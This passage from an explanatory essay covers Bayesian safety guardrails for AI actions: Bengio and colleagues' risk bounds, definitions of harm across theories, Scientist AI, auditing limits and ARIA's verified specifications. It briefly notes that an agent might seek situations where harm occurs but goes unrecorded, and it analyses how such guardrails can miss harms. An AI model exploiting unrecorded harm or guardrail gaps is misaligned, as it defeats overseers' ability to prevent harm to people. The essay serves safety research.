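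A second result allows for data of this kind. The average of $1/P(\tau^* \mid D)$, taken over what the true theory expects to happen next, never rises. A standard inequality then shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior of the true theory never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. In a slightly simplified form, the bound is

$$P(H{=}1 \mid x, \tau^*, D) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \,:\, P(\tau \mid D)\, \ge\, \delta P(\tau^*)} P(H{=}1 \mid x, \tau, D).$$

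The AI keeps every theory whose posterior meets the threshold and uses the highest risk that any of them predicts. Nobody knows the prior of the true theory, so the designers have to assume a minimum. If they assume one in a thousand and want the bound to fail with probability $\delta$ of at most one in a million, the threshold is one in a billion, and any theory that meets it can block an action by predicting too much risk. A higher $\delta$ would let the AI do more but weaken the guarantee.

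### What "harm" has to mean in each theory

In the formal definition of guaranteed safety, all the world models share one set of states. Bengio and colleagues' theories only have to predict the same observations and give a probability for the same event, $H$. They can explain the observations with different kinds of things, so one theory can include by-product X while another omits it. If the theory with X predicts hospital admissions better, its posterior rises. This is an advantage over a closed schema, which someone would have to revise to add X.

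Every theory must still be able to evaluate harm, and there are several ways to arrange this. Engineers could write a fixed rule that gives the probability of harm in each possible next state $s'$. A theory would then calculate

$$P(H{=}1 \mid x, \tau) = \sum_{s'} P_\tau(s' \mid x)\, P_{\text{harm}}(H{=}1 \mid s').$$

The rule $P_{\text{harm}}$ has to apply to the states of every theory. If it covers only lead, nitrate and chromium, harm from X will not be counted even under a theory that correctly predicts X in the water, so the definition of $H$ reintroduces the old schema.

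Alternatively, the data could record harm directly, such as through diagnoses of poisoning. Theories that posit quite different kinds of things can all predict a diagnosis. Developers then don't need to write a safety constraint, but they do need a process that produces reliable information about harm, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work. They also note that an agent might seek out situations in which harm occurs but goes unrecorded. A doctor who mistakes the effects of X for something else would leave the same gap in the data by accident.

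A third possibility is to describe harm in ordinary language and let the description's meaning vary between theories. For example, the AI could keep both defensible readings of the chromium limit and satisfy each. But it couldn't learn from data about water which reading the overseers intended, so it would also need evidence about the overseers.

The hardest case is a harm that leaves no trace in the data. Suppose two theories predict the same observations, but residents are being poisoned under only one of them. No amount of data will change their relative plausibility. The first theorem excludes such pairs because its rule can underestimate the risk. If the theories have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and predict harm with probabilities of 0.2 and 1, the products are 0.18 and 0.1. The rule picks the first theory and gives a risk of 0.2, even if the second theory is true. The bound for dependent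 data handles this case better, because both theories stay above the threshold and the AI uses the higher risk. But more data of the same kind could never get the action approved, so people would have to find a new kind of measurement or accept the veto.

Both results also require the true theory to have a prior above zero. If the data are independent and the true theory isn't among the candidates, the posterior concentrates on the theories whose predictions come closest to the truth. A theory can predict every sensor reading well and still be wrong about who gets hurt. Designers could reduce this danger by admitting every theory that a computer program can express, but then no computer could calculate the posterior exactly.

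### Scientist AI and the loss of a full audit

Bengio has since made this approach part of a larger programme. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world instead of pursuing goals in it. One part generates theories to account for data, and another uses them to answer questions, with an explicit measure of uncertainty. One use would be to estimate the risk of an AI agent's proposed actions and block those that are too risky. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) lists Scientist AI among the projects in the institute's first round of alignment grants.

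People can't audit such a system the way Dalrymple wanted them to audit a world model, because there may be billions of theories and, in practice, a machine-learned approximation would replace the exact posterior. This resembles Level 2 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, which doesn't require anyone to have reviewed every model. Auditors could examine the prior, the records of harm and the tests of the approximation, but they would have no complete list of the entities in the system's ontology.

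The approximation matters because the important theory may be improbable. In the three-theory example, the poison theory has a posterior probability of two in a million, so a thousand random draws from the posterior would have about one chance in 500 of including it. The system therefore has to search deliberately for plausible theories that predict harm. If it misses the poison theory, the calculated risk will be too low, and the theorem gives no protection because it assumes the correct maximum.

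A partial audit is still possible. When the system rejects a dose, it could show engineers the theory responsible, if it can express that theory in terms they understand. Chemists could then look for the reaction with leaves, and the waterworks might learn of X before anyone fell ill. Reviewing one theory about one decision is a far smaller task than reviewing a whole world model. But this works only for rejections, because if the AI approves a dose for lack of the right theory, it has nothing to show them.

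ARIA's approach makes the opposite tradeoff. People can read the whole specification of a TLS server, and ARIA requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs. But the proofs guarantee nothing about most of the harms overseers fear from a powerful AI, such as a poisoned water supply.

Developers could use the two approaches together. They could prove, in the way ARIA describes, that every command to the dosing pumps passes through a Bayesian guardrail before it takes effect. People could audit that proof in full, but claims about the chemistry would remain probabilistic. An AI could not evade the guardrail, but the guardrail would stop a dose that produces X only if its theories included one in which X harms people.
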